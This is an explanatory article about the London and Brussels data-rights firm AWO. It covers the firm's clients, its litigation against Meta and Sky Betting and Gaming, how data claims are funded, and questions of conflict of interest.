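AWO's London office is presumably larger than its Brussels one, but its size is hard to establish. By the summer of 2024, both British companies had filed accounts up to the end of 2022, but their overview pages at Companies House list only filing dates, not amounts. Chambers and Partners named four lawyers in 2025, so the London office has at least four staff. The law firm's turnover and number of employees are unknown.

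## Clients, funding and conflicts of interest

AWO has worked for individuals, charities, trade unions, regulators, EU institutions and companies. Most public information about these clients comes from AWO itself. The fullest list appears in its 2025 profile in Chambers and Partners, under the label "Provided by AWO". Law directories generally compile such lists from what firms send them, so a client's appearance in a second directory adds little confirmation. Court judgments are better evidence because they name the lawyers on each side and include cases a firm might not choose to advertise.

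### Tanya O'Carroll against Meta

AWO acted as solicitors for Tanya O'Carroll, who founded Amnesty International's technology programme, when she sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in the High Court in November 2022. After she discovered in 2017 that she was pregnant, Facebook was showing her adverts about babies and motherhood before she had told her family, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta settles lawsuit over surveillance business model*. In 2021 she wrote to Meta objecting to its use of her data for direct marketing, and Meta rejected the objection.

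The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing, so O'Carroll had to show that Facebook's targeted adverts were direct marketing. Meta argued that they were not, because it aimed them at groups of at least 100 users rather than at individuals, as Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025) reported. The ICO joined the case to assist the court and agreed with O'Carroll on the law, a view it repeated in its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025).

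The parties settled on 21 March 2025, days before the trial. Meta agreed to stop using O'Carroll's data for direct marketing and related profiling. Naik told the Law Gazette that O'Carroll "effectively got everything she claimed for", but that the settlement set no precedent. Meta still maintains that the right to object does not cover its targeted adverts.

Naik thought the ICO's intervention might matter more than the settlement, since anyone Meta refused could now complain to the ICO for free and would probably win. AWO helped Good Law Project, a campaigning organisation, build an online tool that people have since used to send objections to Meta. Duncan McCann, Good Law Project's head of technology, says in evidence for another case that it helped more than 12,000 people, and that Meta answered them all in July 2025 without addressing the substance of their objections (McCann, 2025, *Witness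 Statement of Duncan McCann*). In September Meta announced that it would ask UK users for consent to personalised adverts. McCann gives his organisation some of the credit, though he was trying to convince a court that it was active in data protection, and the ICO had also been in talks with Meta.

Luminate supported the claim, according to *Gerry Facenna KC leading on claim against Facebook over ‘surveillance advertising’* (2022), a notice from Monckton Chambers, where O'Carroll's lead barrister practises. The notice does not give the amount or state whether the money covered AWO's fees, the risk of having to pay Meta's costs, or both. Luminate's funding record lists only the start-up grant under AWO's name, so this money may have gone to O'Carroll or to another organisation.

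Luminate said at the launch that AWO's work would differ from the strategic litigation Luminate already funded. O'Carroll's claim looks much like that litigation. She was a professional campaigner with a philanthropic backer, and a senior fellow at Foxglove (2025), a non-profit that brings cases against technology companies.

### A gambler's consent

The claimant in *RTM v Bonne Terre*, whose name the courts have withheld, was closer to the ordinary client Luminate had in mind. He was a problem gambler who lost money with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. He argued that the company had broken data protection law in its use of cookies, profiling and marketing, and that this had led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

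AWO had already worked on Cracked Labs' *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry*, an investigation of the data flows around Sky Betting and Gaming that the campaign group Clean Up Gambling commissioned and published. Clean Up Gambling also complained to the ICO. In September 2024 the ICO reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for using advertising cookies without users' consent, according to SBC News' *Sky Bet reprimanded by ICO sweep of unlawful cookies* (2024).

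On 23 January 2025 the High Court judge Collins Rice ruled for RTM. She accepted that he had taken deliberate steps indicating consent to the marketing. But she held that valid consent also depended on his state of mind or how freely he had chosen, and that his gambling had impaired his choice too much. All the company's activities over the two years were therefore unlawful.

The company appealed and won on all five grounds. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), which names AWO as RTM's solicitors, holds that the test for consent is objective. A company must prove that the person did something that signified agreement, typically ticking a box, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the person's mind or whether he was vulnerable.

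Warby, who wrote the judgment, thought the High Court's test would leave companies unsure whether any consent was valid. He wrote that the judge had in effect measured the quality of RTM's consent on a scale without a clear unit or threshold. She had also accepted that RTM wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it". Warby's argument about certainty is strong, but it does little to help addicts, who may tick the box because of their addiction.

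The High Court judge devised the test herself, and RTM's lawyers had never argued for it. On appeal, AWO's side had to defend a win based on reasoning it had not put forward. The company also succeeded on the ground that it had been given no fair chance to answer the test.

RTM can still argue that the company used his data unfairly. Warby suggested that it might be unfair for a company to process someone's data when it knew, or should have known, that a disability or outside pressure had compromised that person's ability to choose. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) advises companies to watch this line of argument. RTM also asked the Supreme Court to restore a subjective element to consent and to consider two procedural questions. The court gave him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, but its case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v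 RTM (Appellant)* (2026), does not specify which part. It is unclear who has paid for RTM's case.

### Organisations, public bodies and companies

According to its own profile, AWO acted for Worker Info Exchange on the gig economy and for Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, on facial recognition. The profile lists the public service union UNISON and the Trades Union Congress (TUC) as clients under workers' rights, but does not describe the work AWO did for them.

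Legal 500 reports that Just Treatment, a health charity, and some individuals instructed AWO to challenge NHS England's policy on the National Data Opt-Out, which lets patients keep confidential health information out of research and planning. The dispute is about whether the opt-out does enough to honour the wider right to object. McCann says Good Law Project worked with Just Treatment and paid for a formal letter threatening the NHS with legal action in April 2025. He does not name AWO in that passage, but the letter was probably part of the same challenge. If so, Good Law Project paid at least part of Just Treatment's bill.

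In Brussels, AWO worked with the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation. In 2022, the observatory's working group on access to platform data published a draft code of conduct for sharing such data with researchers under the GDPR. Vermeulen had written about the same problem for the Knight Institute. AWO also wrote a study of digital advertising for the European Commission. The study, published in January 2023, found a case for reforming the industry, which depends on tracking and profiling people.

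The ICO is a client of AWO and occasionally takes part in its cases. According to AWO's profile, the agency advised the regulator on the data protection risks of using machine learning to comply with the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content. Software that scans posts for such content must process a lot of personal data, much of it about people who have done nothing wrong.

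The company in AWO's profile is "a major internet browser provider", which AWO advised on new methods of ad attribution, or working out whether an advert led to a sale. Advertisers usually do this by tracking people from site to site, but the newer methods aim to give them useful totals without revealing what any one person did.

### Work on AI

AI is a growing part of AWO's practice, but much of that work applies existing data protection law to new systems. AWO advised the Serpentine Gallery in London on *The Call*, an exhibition with an AI choir. Legal 500 says AWO helped design a "data governance experiment". In a project like this, that means deciding who controls the singers' recordings and on what terms others may use them.

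Other clients want advice on what the law should be. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that Legal 500 lists as a key client, commissioned a legal analysis from AWO for its 2023 work on regulating AI in the UK. Audibert's work for EU policymakers covers AI and surveillance, according to Legal 500. Lawrence-Archer was chief operating officer of the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation before writing a guide for lawyers on transparency in public sector AI, according to Chambers and Partners.

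AWO also publishes the Algorithm Governance Roundup, a newsletter of policy news, research and interviews. Esme Harrington leads it, according to the Social Science Research Council. Its 24th issue, in September 2025, carried an interview with Ema Prović of the EU's AI Office, who had led work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The November issue featured OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for auditing private AI systems. The newsletter is nominally monthly but, judging by AWO's posts, sometimes skips a month.

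It is unclear who funds the newsletter. AWO ran extracts from it in the summer of 2025 alongside its advertisements for privacy services in Australia, so it has some commercial use. If it brings in compliance clients, it may not need a grant.

### Who pays for a data case

Few individuals in England can afford to pay lawyers by the hour to sue a company like Meta. Under a conditional fee agreement, the lawyers charge little or nothing unless the client wins. If the client wins, the lawyers can add a success fee, which normally comes out of the client's compensation, so these agreements are not much help when the compensation is small.

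The loser-pays rule, which was a danger to David Carroll, can also help claimants. Someone with a modest loss can instruct good lawyers if the defendant is likely to end up paying most of the bill. The High Court made an interim costs order when it allowed RTM's claim, according to the Court of Appeal's notice of the appeal hearing, *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)* (2026). Such an order usually gives the winner part of the costs early. Fifteen months later, RTM lost the judgment on which the order was based. A firm that had counted on that money would have had to plan for losing it, while its client faced a possible bill from the other side.

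The risk of that bill often stops individuals from suing. Naik told the Law Gazette that the low point of his career was telling people with very good cases that the costs could ruin them. A philanthropic backer, campaigning organisation or insurer can take on this risk. Commercial litigation funders can too, but they want a share of the winnings, so they usually back only high-value claims, as Legal Cheek's *Meta and the billion-pound class action* explains.

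Policy and compliance work provides steadier income than litigation, where payment can take years or never come. The client agrees a price, AWO delivers a study or a set of policies, and payment doesn't depend on a court ruling. This makes it sensible to do consultancy alongside litigation.

### Mass claims after *Lloyd v Google*

Mass claims could have made data litigation pay for itself. In *Lloyd v Google*, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of roughly four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked through Apple's Safari browser in 2011 and 2012. He relied on a court rule that lets one person represent everybody with the same interest, without asking them to sign up. At about £750 each, the claims would have totalled roughly £3 billion, enough to interest a commercial funder, though no single claim would have been large enough.

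The rule requires the interests to match, so Lloyd did not try to prove what any particular user had suffered. He asked for the same sum for each user, arguing that they had all lost control of their data.

The Supreme Court rejected this in November 2021. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation only for damage or distress that a breach had caused, not for the breach alone. To assess that, a court would have to look at each user's situation, which Lloyd's method avoided. He could have asked for a declaration that Google had broken the law and left individuals to claim compensation afterwards. But a declaration brings in no money, so a commercial funder would have little reason to pay for it.

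AWO had launched between two rulings in this case. In 2019 the Court of Appeal sided with Lloyd, and Luminate's announcement the following year included "claims for mass misuse of data" in the plan. Encouraged by the Court of Appeal's decision, McCann sued Google in 2020 on behalf of about five million children who used YouTube, but he dropped the claim after the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Although the Supreme Court had interpreted the older Act, its ruling also discouraged claims under the GDPR, such as his. AWO's 2025 profile mentions no mass claim.

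One of the two remaining routes is for people to authorise a non-profit to sue for them, but they have to come forward. Good Law Project helped 1,746 people send data requests to Reform UK, a political party, and only 51 of them, about 3%, went on to make a claim. Reform UK applied to have even this small case thrown out, partly by arguing that Good Law Project was not the kind of organisation the law allows to bring it.

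Competition law still permits claims that cover everyone who does not opt out. Legal Futures' *Law firm launches collective action against Facebook on behalf of 44m users* describes one that accuses Facebook of abusing its dominant position in the social network market and is backed by the commercial funder Innsworth. This approach works only against dominant companies, and it suits large, investor-backed litigation firms better than a small agency.

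### Has the model supported itself?

Luminate hoped that the model would be financially sustainable and that "numerous firms" would adopt it. AWO was still in business six years after its launch, when it was representing RTM in the Court of Appeal, and its small Belgian company made a profit in 2024. But without income figures for the British companies, outsiders cannot tell how far fees cover the cost of AWO's litigation.

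Big Brother Watch, Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute depend largely on donations or grants, so part of what AWO earns from such clients is philanthropic money. Luminate's support for O'Carroll's claim was more direct. It is therefore also hard to say what "supporting itself" means for AWO. Being grant-funded does not make the client income unreliable, and these clients can still take their business elsewhere. But if foundations lost interest in data rights, AWO would probably lose clients as well as backers.

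AWO seems to have kept some of its promise of affordable advice. One client told Chambers and Partners that it provides "very good service and good value", but directory testimonials tend to come from satisfied clients, and this one gives no prices.

Most of the organisations connected with AWO's cases work differently from it. Foxglove is a non-profit, and Good Law Project is a campaign group that hires outside solicitors, including the commercial firm Pallas Partners for its claim against Reform UK. Foxglove and Hausfeld, a firm that specialises in group claims, worked together on McCann's YouTube claim. Claimants can find lawyers without AWO, but these organisations do not replicate its combination of litigation for individuals, compliance advice and policy research. There may be imitators elsewhere.

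### Working for regulators and against companies

AWO advises regulators and companies, sues other companies, and writes studies that may influence the laws that apply to all of them. This may be a conflict of interest, depending partly on how the term is defined.

The SRA's Code of Conduct for Firms defines conflicts of interest narrowly. A conflict between clients exists when a firm's duties to two or more of them clash in the same matter or a related one. The firm must refuse to act if there is such a conflict or a significant risk of one. There are exceptions for clients who share a substantially common interest or are competing for the same thing, but only if the clients agree in writing and the firm protects their confidential information. A firm can never act where its own interests conflict with its client's. It also cannot normally act against a former client whose confidential information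 would help a new client, unless it has effective safeguards or the former client consents.

Under these rules, AWO may sue Meta while helping another company comply with the law, and may argue for stricter regulation in a policy paper even if a client would prefer looser regulation. The rules bind the licensed law firm, and a separate code places similar duties on solicitors personally. A policy adviser at an unlicensed company is not bound by such a professional code, though EU contracts normally require contractors to disclose conflicts of interest.

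The ICO is AWO's most sensitive client because people with data complaints sometimes need to challenge the regulator, and a firm that earns fees from it could be tempted to advise them not to. There is little sign of this in AWO's cases. In O'Carroll's case, the ICO supported AWO's client. In RTM's appeal, the ICO agreed with Sky Betting and Gaming that the High Court's test was wrong, while AWO's side defended the judgment. The ICO had its own lawyers in the appeal, and its known work with AWO concerned a different subject. It is unclear whether that work overlapped in time with either case.

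The Commission's advertising study raises a different problem because it appeared about two months after O'Carroll sued Meta. AWO was therefore assessing an industry for a public body while litigating against one of its largest companies over the same practices. Meta was not AWO's client, and O'Carroll and the Commission were not opponents, so the SRA's definition would hardly apply. But AWO had an interest in one side of the argument, which readers of the study would want to know.

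The unnamed browser maker is harder to assess. AWO's profile lists cases against Google, which makes the most widely used browser. Google has worked on new forms of ad attribution, but so have other browser makers. If the client was Google, AWO would have had to check carefully whether the matters were related. The client was more likely a competitor. In that case, AWO's policy work could have favoured technology the client was developing, though nothing on record shows that it did.

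There is a reasonable case for keeping all this work in one agency. A lawyer who has read Meta's defence knows which parts of a privacy policy a company will rely on when someone objects, which helps both regulators and companies that want to avoid claims. Few lawyers specialise in this field, so regulators would have few advisers to choose from if they excluded everyone who had sued a technology company. Compliance fees also help keep litigators employed between cases. The argument is weaker for policy studies, because public bodies can commission those from researchers who have no claims in progress.

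Funders can also create conflicts. Luminate had reason to want a precedent from O'Carroll's claim, while O'Carroll could get what she had asked for by settling. She settled, so Luminate's support did not keep the case going against her interests. Lawrence-Archer also sits on the legal panel of LawforChange, which funds legal actions in the public interest. If AWO applied to it for money, he would have an interest on both sides and need to stay out of the decision. There is no record of LawforChange funding an AWO case.
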